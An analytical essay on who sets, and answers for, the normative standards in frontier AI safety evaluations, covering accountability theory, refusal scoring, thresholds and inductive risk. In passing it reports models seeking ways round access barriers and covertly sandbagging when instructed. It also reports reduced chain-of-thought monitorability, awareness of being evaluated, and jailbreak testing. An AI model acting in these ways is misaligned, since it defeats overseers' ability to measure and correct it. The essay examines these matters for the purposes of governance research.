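# Who should be accountable for the normative standard built into AI safety evaluations

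## Safety claims, evaluations and accountability

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, but the same abilities could help somebody break into a bank's network or grow a dangerous virus. The companies that train these models therefore test them before release and publish a statement that the model is safe enough to use, often in a document called a system card. Judging a model "safe enough" requires a standard as well as test results. The standard specifies which harms count, which errors are worse, how much risk is acceptable and how much proof to demand. For frontier AI, the developer mostly sets that standard. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that the company under scrutiny thus decides which risks everyone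 else should accept.

### What a safety evaluation tests

A safety evaluation is a structured test, or set of tests, of whether a model could cause serious harm, whether it would, and whether the safeguards around it work. The distinction between "could" and "would" is standard in the field. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, separates a system's capabilities from its propensities (what it tends to do with them) and treats both as necessary for judging how likely harm is.

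OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) alongside the model on 3 September 2026. One of its capability tests uses 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, written by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists whom SecureBio recruited for comparison averaged 22.1%. OpenAI used 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as its "indicative threshold". Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% when OpenAI counted its refusals to answer as correct.

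OpenAI tested the model's behaviour by giving it professional tasks and putting a barrier in its way, such as an access-denied error. A well-behaved model respects the barrier. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outer layers of protection the model has in normal use.

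Those protections, or safeguards, need their own tests. They include refusals that the developer trains into the model, software that monitors conversations and blocks some of them, and bans on abusive accounts. Testers attack them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published two days before the release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of jailbreaks aimed at hacking assistance, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

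### From a test result to a release

International standards for product safety treat risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and percentages such as a score on virology questions measure neither. To estimate risk from such a score, an analyst has to work out who might misuse the model, how much it would help them, what else would stand in their way and how bad the result could be. Much of this is conjecture. For example, OpenAI tests laboratory troubleshooting because it "hypothesizes" that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. If the main obstacles lie elsewhere, the same score implies a different level of risk.

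Tests can also miss a model's worst behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and OpenAI attaches the same warning to its capability results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over.

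Even when the analyst has an estimate, somebody must still decide whether the risk is acceptable, and the literature on risk management treats this as a separate stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. An organisation first sets its criteria, then identifies risks and analyses their likelihood and consequences. It then compares the results with the criteria and decides whether to accept the risk or reduce it further. Risk managers call this comparison "risk evaluation", but here "evaluation" means the tests, as it does in AI.

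The published result of the comparison is a safety claim, a statement that a model is safe enough, or its risks adequately reduced, for some use or release. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) defines safety claims as published assertions, likely to inform governance, technical standards or procurement, about how safe or controllable a highly capable general-purpose model is or how far its risks to society have been reduced. Such claims are distinctive because they are normative. "The model completes 60% of the tasks" is a description that anyone with the same tasks and model could check, whereas "the model is safe enough" and "its risks are adequately mitigated" are judgements.

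Because developers often mix the two kinds of sentence, Vishwarupe and colleagues add a decision rule for research papers. A claim counts as normative if researchers use it in the abstract, conclusion or policy implications to argue that a model should be deployed, that a threshold has been crossed or that a safeguard is adequate. A benchmark score reported without such an argument does not count. Classifying claims by their use seems right, because one paper might report "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" only as a laboratory result, while another might base its whole case for release on it.

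Thresholds make the line between description and judgement harder to see. Once someone has made the judgement to set a threshold at 31%, "Astra scored above it" is a plain description. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by statistical methods, uses δ for the corresponding quantity, the rate of failure that society will accept in a given setting. δ is an acceptance criterion, the stated level or condition at which a risk is treated as acceptable. Under this proposal, someone other than the developer has to set δ before testing, because it can't be inferred from a system's behaviour and a test has no pass mark without it.

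OpenAI's assessment of Astra's hacking ability covers every step from a benchmark score to a risk classification. Astra first got a perfect score on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new set from more recently disclosed vulnerabilities, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. Experts then had the model attack a hardened browser, supervising it without giving it ideas. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on severe risks.

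OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and tested them. The 91.5% refusal rate was one of the results. Before the public launch, its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards, in the announcement's words, "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

The word "sufficiently" adds a judgment to the description. In that jailbreak test, about one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, and further layers of protection stand behind them. Whether that is good enough depends on how much risk one is willing to accept, and the announcement gives no figure for the risk that remained or for the level that would have stopped the release. The verdict may still be right, but a reader could accept every measurement in the document and reject the conclusion without making a factual error.

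### The actors

The developer, which EU law calls the provider, trains the model, runs most of the tests and decides when to release it. External evaluators test the model or review the developer's safety claims, as SecureBio and the security company Irregular did for Astra. Government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models but generally cannot forbid a release.

Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that, since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had legal powers as a regulator, exercised through its AI Office, to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write the common definitions and procedures that companies and regulators use. An ISO guide defines safety as freedom from risk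 that is not tolerable. This definition is sensible, but it does not specify who decides what is tolerable or to whom they are accountable.

### What accountability means

People use the word "accountability" for almost anything they like in an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared the concept to a dustbin full of good intentions. He wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether a given arrangement was accountability.

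On this definition, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue, and the forum is a particular person or body, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor has a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A minister who must explain a failed policy to parliament, take hostile questions and perhaps resign is accountable in this sense. Issuing a press release about the policy does not make a minister accountable unless someone can demand answers.

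Scholars have disagreed about the last element. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, arguing that otherwise the actor is merely passing on information without commitment. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", to include bad publicity and leave room for ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but are good at getting wrongs put right. The forum also need not impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, may expose waste and leave it to parliament to act.

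Bovens had public authorities in mind, above all those of the European Union, but the definition also fits a software company fairly well. The actor can be any organisation, and the forum need not be its superior, just as courts are not the superiors of the people who appear before them. If the AI Office asks a developer why it accepted a model that tried to get round barriers in 19% of test runs, the developer has to reply. The Office can question the reply, run its own tests and then request changes. This process contains all of Bovens's elements, at least formally.

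Accountability is retrospective because the actor answers for something it has already done. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later treatment, keeps this feature and begins the sequence with the actor's duty to give reasons, followed by debate with the forum. The definition does not require the forum to wait for an AI disaster. The forum can examine the decision to release a system as soon as that decision is made. Bovens classes public consultation before the decision as participation rather than accountability. Such consultation may improve the standard, but it does not make anyone answer for past conduct.

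Transparency, which means making information available, is easy to confuse with accountability. OpenAI published Astra's test scores, but publication alone does not oblige the company to answer any particular reader. Bovens regards openness as an important precondition for accountability, because a forum without information cannot ask good questions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication is also insufficient because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want independent auditors to have access to non-public material, so that outsiders need not rely on companies "checking their own homework".

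Responsibility for a task is different from accountability. An engineer whose job is to run the virology test is responsible for running it properly, but is accountable only if someone can call for an explanation and act on the answer. English is unusual in having separate words for the two. Dutch has a similar pair, *verantwoordelijkheid* and *verantwoording*, and Bovens (2007) observes in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* that both derive from the verb for answering.

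Legal liability is a duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, for example, treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. A court could order a developer to pay for the damage a defective system caused without asking why the developer had thought its risks acceptable. Liability and accountability overlap because a court is also one of Bovens's forums, and in his view the clearest, since it applies detailed legal standards. But liability for damage usually requires a victim and a provable injury, whereas a forum can question a safety claim that has so far hurt nobody.

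### Explicit, attributable, contestable

To hold someone accountable for an evaluation standard, a forum needs to know what the standard is and whose it is, and outsiders need a way to object. Three terms cover these needs. A standard is explicit if someone has written it down, identified it as a choice and given the reasons for it. A decision is attributable if it can be traced to an identified person or body with the authority to make it. It is contestable if outsiders can challenge it on stated grounds before someone able to change it.

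The first of these requires more than disclosure. OpenAI disclosed that it counted Astra's refusals as correct answers, and explained that unadjusted scores could understate what the model can do. Martino Lena accepts that the practice is defensible, but points out that it is also a choice about whether it is better to overrate a model's abilities or to miss them, and that the system card does not distinguish this choice from a technical matter. By the definition above, the practice is public but only partly explicit.

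A standard can have any one of the three properties without the other two. For example, developers might circulate an unsigned guideline to release a model only if it refuses 95% of jailbreaks, with a note that requiring 99% would block too much legitimate security work. This standard is explicit, but no identified body with authority adopted it, and there is nowhere to send an objection.

OpenAI's sentence about Astra's safeguards is close to the reverse. It attributes the determination to the company's leadership, with advice from a named group. Taken alone, it does not specify a level at which the safeguards would have been insufficient or a way for outsiders to challenge the determination.

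A decision that is only contestable is an odder case, but a possible one. A developer could set up an independent appeals panel with power to suspend a release, and let any researcher bring a complaint that a test was faulty, while keeping secret both the level of risk it accepts and who approved the model. Researchers could win cases by showing that a score was wrong or that the testers used an outdated version of the model. They could not argue that the accepted level of risk was too high, because they would not know what it was. Martino Lena makes the general point that outsiders can contest a value choice only if they can see it and recognize it as a choice rather than as part of the method.

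## The value choices inside an evaluation standard

Many choices in an evaluation standard look like technical settings, which is easiest to see in a system much simpler than a frontier model. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which would probably include this one, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define "appropriate". Suppose 20 people in 10,000 have melanoma. A program that labels every mole harmless is then 99.8% accurate but misses every cancer.

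Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that the developer of such a program has to make, each of which involves an assumption. The first is the metric. Plain accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Penalizing missed cancers more heavily would correct this, but any choice of penalty assumes that a death can be weighed against some number of unnecessary check-ups. The second is how to balance metrics such as recall, the share of real melanomas that the program catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. The popular F-score combines the two in a way that makes it hard to tell how much each one counted. The third is the set of test photographs. If few of them show black women, the overall score is little evidence of how well the program works for black women. The fourth is the threshold for acceptable performance, which might be that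 of an average dermatologist or of the best one. A program that replaces a specialist's check-up should arguably beat the specialist, while one that only supplements visits to a family doctor may not need to perform as well.

Frontier models pose further difficulties because nobody has a set of correctly labelled catastrophes to test them against, and a model may refuse to complete the test. Evaluating them involves about seven value choices: which harms count and whose, what to compare the risk with, how to score an unclear result, where to put the threshold, how much margin to leave, when to stop testing, and who has to prove what.

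### Which harms, and whose

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standardised tests run on many models. Of these, 170 covered only risks that were already well understood, mostly with prompts written in advance. Pass or fail rates were the main or only measure in 166, so an insult and a usable recipe for a poison can each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinctions. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative, but the pattern is strong enough to hold despite many coding errors.

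Measurement can establish how often a harm is likely to come up. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of sexual ones. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of prompts a model doesn't refuse on each subject by how common that subject is in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. By that formula, an unrefused request about self-harm turns up about once in 90,000 queries and an unrefused sexual request about once in 110. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Counting conversations can't establish how many sexual stories are as bad as one answer that helps somebody hurt themselves.

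Someone has to decide how much weight an evaluation gives to failures of different severity. Yu and colleagues consulted experts for their own trial benchmark, on how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress, and gave four levels of severity the values 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so one case at the top level counts as much as ten cases two levels down. They also had to choose between the rate of failures and the total burden of harm. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A parent choosing a chatbot would want the rate, while a health ministry would probably want the total.

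People also disagree about what is harmful, and ratings of the same scenario sometimes differ systematically between demographic groups. Yu and colleagues treat such disagreement as information about whose values a benchmark reflects. Averaging the ratings would remove the disagreement from the score without resolving it.

Developers of frontier models make this choice mainly through the list of dangers they test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only Meta committed to scanning for new kinds of risk after release. Developers also set priorities within the list. OpenAI groups biological and chemical weapons in one category but focuses on biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. This is reasonable, and evidence about past outbreaks and attacks can inform it, but it is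 still a decision about which deadly threats to look for first.

The developer then has to combine the separate risks. Ziosi and colleagues note that most developers judge each risk on its own and leave open whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable. Some established industries let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. This is fairly easy to do when both are risks of death, but much harder when one is a loss of privacy and the other is an epidemic.

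### Total or marginal risk

A model's total risk is all the harm that may come from it, and its marginal risk is what it adds to a chosen baseline. Developers mostly work with marginal risk, for good reasons. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, point out that catastrophes are too rare to yield a reliable absolute probability, but a comparison can be informative without one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also argues that marginal risk is a useful measure for models that anyone can download, because releasing a model that only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds little risk.

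Uplift studies measure what a model adds by comparing what people achieve with its help and without it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes internet search as the usual comparison, but an experiment can't establish what the comparison should be. Williams and colleagues list four baselines: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' policies and concludes that they don't consistently specify whether the baseline already includes modern AI.

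The choice of baseline matters a great deal over several releases. Suppose a developer will release any model that raises the yearly chance of some attack by no more than 10% over the models already available. If each release uses the full allowance, the chance more than doubles after eight releases, even though each one meets the rule. With the baseline fixed at 2023, the same rule would block the second release. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem, in which the total rises undetected. They add that developers' baselines differ so much that outsiders can't add up the results. A percentage can also mislead by itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

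A competitor's model is the most disputed baseline. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework referred to this baseline, explicitly or by implication. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI has to judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that burdensome precautions achieve little if an attacker can use the other model.

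Williams and colleagues object that a company can't easily know how capable a rival's model is or what protections surround it. They add that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, and that two models may be more dangerous together than either is alone. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. These objections seem strongest for everyday harms. The companies' argument has more force when the threat is a determined attacker who needs only one unprotected model, provided the companies know that such a model exists.

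Anthropic has rewritten its policy since that brief. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company has not lowered any existing mitigation, but it now presents some as recommendations for the whole industry because it thinks they make sense only if others adopt them too. It also promises to match competitors' mitigations that work better and cost about the same. Comparisons with competitors can therefore lead a company to raise its standard as well as lower it.

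### How to score a refusal

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 tasks that test a dangerous capability, and will treat the model as dangerous if it scores 70% or more. The model completes 55 tasks, fails 25 and refuses 20.

| Rule for refusals | Calculation | Score | Reaches 70%? | Refused tasks the model could supposedly do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 55 of 100 | 55% | No | 0 |
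| Leave out | 55 of 80 | 68.75% | No | 13.75 |
| Count as successes | 75 of 100 | 75% | Yes | 20 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The rules rest on different assumptions about the 20 refused tasks, shown in the last column. Leaving refusals out amounts to assuming the model would do as well on them as on the other tasks. To reach the threshold, the model would have to be able to complete 15 of the 20 refused tasks.

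Whether the model can complete the 20 tasks it refused is a question of fact, and a developer can investigate it by testing a "helpful-only" version, one that doesn't refuse. If that version completed 12 of them, the score would be 67%, and that would mostly settle the argument. Without such a test, the developer has to decide whether it is worse to overrate the model or to underrate it. If the score is meant to show what an ordinary user can get out of the released model, a refusal counts as a failure, and 55% is the most relevant figure until somebody finds a jailbreak.

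In the GPT-6 Astra system card, this choice changes the result of one test. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to produce a biological weapon, which people normally learn only by doing laboratory work. OpenAI's threshold was 80%. Astra scored 63.33% (38 questions), but its score rose to 90% (54 questions) when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. Excluding the 16 refused or incomplete answers would have given 38 of 44, or about 86%, so Astra falls below the threshold only if they are counted as failures.

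OpenAI is fairly open about this. It gives both scores for each of its four tests of laboratory skill, says it used the same rule in earlier system cards, and calls the adjusted score a "conservative upper bound". It also acknowledges that better safety training makes Astra look more dangerous under this rule, because Astra refuses more often than its predecessors did on some of these tests. The company attributes the largest jumps in score mostly to that training. A commentary on the card, *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, also treats the jumps as probable artefacts of the scoring.

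"Conservative" here means careful not to miss a danger. A vaccine researcher who loses access to a useful tool because of an inflated score might call the opposite rule conservative. The stakes here were moderate. Counting refusals as successes raised the number of tests over their thresholds from two to three, and the other three tests came out the same under either rule. OpenAI then treated Astra as "High" risk in biology as a precaution, but did not say whether two tests would have been enough.

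The same document describes other ways to handle refusals. SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the virology questions, excludes refusals from its own scores. For the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI also tested helpful-only versions of the model, which do not refuse. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher score. A model without refusals is evidently not always more capable, so even this remedy is imperfect.

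### The threshold and the safety margin

For three of its four tests of laboratory skill, OpenAI set the threshold near the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It can estimate that score by testing a few dozen people, though for one of the tests it had 12. But OpenAI can't use that estimate to show that a model becomes dangerous at the 80th percentile rather than at the 50th or the 95th. For three newer tests of biological design, it relied mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that setting a threshold was difficult.

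Thresholds in older industries refer more directly to harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. People chose these numbers and could have chosen others, but anyone who disputes them can see what harm is at issue.

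Critics want AI developers to define tolerable risk more precisely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives every company less than 25% for defining risk tolerances in terms that outsiders can verify. Putting a number on tolerable risk would still involve a value choice, but the choice would be much harder to mistake for a technical setting.

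A safety margin is a gap that the developer leaves between the measured result and the acceptance criterion in case the measurement is wrong. An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 10 tonnes might design it for 20. In the 100-task example, a developer who leaves out refusals gets a score of 68.75% on 80 tasks, with the usual 95% confidence interval running from about 59% to 79%. After calculating the interval, the developer still has to decide whether to act on the middle of it, which is below the 70% threshold, or on the upper end, which is well above.

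Sampling error is also easier to deal with than other sources of error. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for a margin that also covers improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people find ways around. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often include no margin at all. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by a safety factor, as in engineering, which experts could help to estimate. Experience may eventually show how far test results tend to understate failures in use. How large a margin to leave for the remaining error depends on how much harm the error would do and who would suffer it.

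### When to stop testing

More testing can always turn up something new. In the browser test, Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours, so a tester who had stopped after a day would have recorded none. If a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. Evaluators can use this calculation to work out how many trials greater certainty requires, but not to decide whether it is worth the delay. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful when models can often recognize a test.

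Some of the outside testing of Astra was limited by time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had three days. It saw little misbehaviour, but in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning effort, the model's written reasoning referred to being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its results were not substantial evidence about whether the model was well behaved, because of this awareness and the short testing time. The UK's AI Security Institute didn't complete its tests of how easily others could monitor Astra during long tasks. OpenAI reports both limitations in the system card, and it had other evidence from its own, much larger tests. Martino Lena includes the decision to stop testing among the decisions that shape a model's safety profile and that developers don't have to disclose as decisions.

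### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on whether the burden of proof rests on those who call a model safe or on those who call it dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. This put the burden on showing that the model didn't need the protections. OpenAI did something similar when it treated Astra as "High" risk in biology. Measurement can reduce the uncertainty, but as long as some remains, somebody has to choose the default. Philosophers have long argued that this choice should depend on how bad each kind of error would be.

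OpenAI faced a harder decision of this sort over monitoring. Astra writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts, and other software can check this text for signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI reports that monitorability, the extent to which such checks work, is substantially lower for Astra than for earlier models. Astra tends to write less and often omits what a monitor would need. It is also better at controlling what it writes. When OpenAI gave it arbitrary rules for its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra followed them in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

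OpenAI also told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, and to hide it. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. More reassuringly, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every successful attack in a test with a planted decoy system, and Astra couldn't hide the long calculations needed for difficult mathematical side tasks.

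OpenAI gives two main reasons for releasing Astra. The worrying results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors, and in its alignment tests, Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI regards the model's own good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

Tests can show how far monitorability fell and, less certainly, how far behaviour improved. They can't determine how much improvement would justify a given loss of monitorability. The evidence for better behaviour also depends partly on monitoring, since a model that can underperform unnoticed might also behave well only while someone is testing it. OpenAI could have required stronger evidence of alignment before release to compensate for the reduced monitorability. It judged that the evidence it had was enough, which may be right, but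 a more cautious company could have delayed release after seeing the same results.

OpenAI says in the system card that it will not accept more degradation in monitorability "beyond a limit, without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't state the limit. Martino Lena reads this as a claim that OpenAI will accept no further loss of monitorability, but the wording is weaker than that.

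## Why better science alone does not settle the standard

Better tests could remove much of the uncertainty about a model such as Astra. They might show what it can do when it doesn't refuse, and perhaps whether it behaves equally well when nobody is testing it. But philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s that some uncertainty always remains, and that deciding how much to tolerate is partly an ethical matter. They call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific claim.

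### The argument from inductive risk

The best-known version takes up only six pages. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, was unimpressed by the usual reasons for saying that science involves values, such as that scientists choose which problems to study, or that they are human and have prejudices. An opponent can reply that the choice of a problem comes before the science starts, and that good scientists try to keep their prejudices out of it. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist makes value judgements while doing the scientific work itself. The argument runs as follows:

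1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Accepting a hypothesis therefore involves a value judgement.

Rudner's example for the fourth step compares a drug with a batch of belt buckles. We would want to be very sure that the drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, but we would accept on weaker evidence that the buckles aren't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously framed the problem that way.

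Statistical tests express the same choice as a number. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, a critique of the argument, Henschen (2021) imagines an experiment in which 100 rats receive dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant, and 100 do not. Pathologists find malignant tumours in 25 of the exposed rats and 15 of the others. If dioxin were harmless, chance alone would produce an excess at least this large about 4% of the time. A researcher who uses the common 5% cut-off will conclude that dioxin causes cancer, and one who uses a 1% cut-off will not. Rudner quotes a statistician as saying there is "nothing sacred" about the usual cut-offs.

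A stricter cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. As Heather Douglas points out in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), a researcher can reduce both errors at once only with a better experiment, such as one with more animals, and in the 1990s a two-year cancer study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million. False alarms about dioxin lead to too much regulation, which harms industry, while missed dangers lead to too little, which harms public health. A scientist has to compare these harms to choose the cut-off deliberately.

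Douglas's main addition to Rudner's argument is that such choices come up long before anyone accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of dioxin in rats that became central to regulation. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The third count, which the paper industry requested in 1990, used a new classification meant to be clearer, but the seven experts still disagreed and settled the doubtful cases by majority vote. They could also tell which rats had received the higher doses, because dioxin had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats. They could therefore foresee that calling borderline growths harmless would make dioxin look safer.

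Interpreting the results required another such choice. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, which might mean that low doses are safe or that 50 rats per group are too few to reveal an increase of one percentage point. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists set limits about 100 times higher than those that did not, such as the United States.

Douglas argues that values help scientists decide how to handle doubt but are not evidence, so wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. Scientists can leave ethical values out where there is almost no doubt, or where an error would affect nobody outside the field.

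### A cut-off for danger

The fourth step of Rudner's argument can take a mathematical form. Suppose a developer must treat a model either as dangerous, by withholding it or adding costly protections, or as safe. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger, each measured against the result of the correct verdict. Treating the model as dangerous is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. Treating it as safe has an expected cost of pM. The first cost is lower, and the developer should treat the model as dangerous, when

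p > F / (F + M).

This rule applies the Bayes criterion (Jeffrey, 1956, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*), which is to choose the action with the highest expected value. The cut-off is 1% if a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 20% if it is four times as bad.

Two experts could both read the evidence correctly, agree that the probability of danger is 5%, and still disagree about releasing the model if each held one of these views about the losses. With F set at 1, both expect a loss of 0.95 from treating the model as dangerous. The first expects a loss of 4.95 from treating it as safe and so wants to hold it back, while the second expects a loss of only 0.2 and so would release it.

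More testing might end this disagreement in practice. If it moved the probability of danger to 0.1% or 60%, the two experts would reach the same verdict. But their cut-offs would still differ, and they would disagree again over the next model whose probability fell between 1% and 20%. An outsider who sees only the verdict "safe enough" also can't tell whether the developer thinks danger is very unlikely or just puts great weight on avoiding false alarms. New evidence could refute only the first opinion.

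The rule also requires a value for p, and nobody has a reliable one for catastrophes. Jeffrey noted that many statisticians in the 1950s thought such numbers were often impossible to justify. One alternative, the minimax criterion, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In a simple choice between releasing and withholding a model, it would forbid every release where M is greater than F, however small the chance of danger. Jeffrey thought minimax was too pessimistic as a general rule but reasonable on some occasions, and observed that nobody had explained which occasions those were. A developer who can't estimate p still has to choose how cautious to be.

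### Three ways to keep values out

Jeffrey rejects Rudner's first premise, that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve one of them badly, and adopting the stricter standard for everyone would mean rejecting a batch that is good enough for the monkeys. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should report the probability of the hypothesis and let each user decide. He admits that this is far from ordinary practice, since physics textbooks don't print a probability beside each law.

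Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. Douglas has since objected that this creates an endless series of probabilities about probabilities, but Henschen replies that in practice the series is short. In the rat experiment, it leads back to the statistical assumptions, then to whether the pathologists read the slides correctly, and ends there. Henschen is probably right about where researchers stop, though a follower of Rudner could say that stopping means deciding that the remaining doubt doesn't matter.

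Douglas also worries, more practically, that the people who use the results never learn about the choices made at the microscope. Henschen suggests reporting the extremes, counting every borderline growth first as malignant and then as harmless. OpenAI did something similar when it published two scores for tests in which Astra had refused to answer. This works well for one or two choices, but ten independent choices with two options each produce 1,024 combinations, and a safety evaluation can easily involve more than ten.

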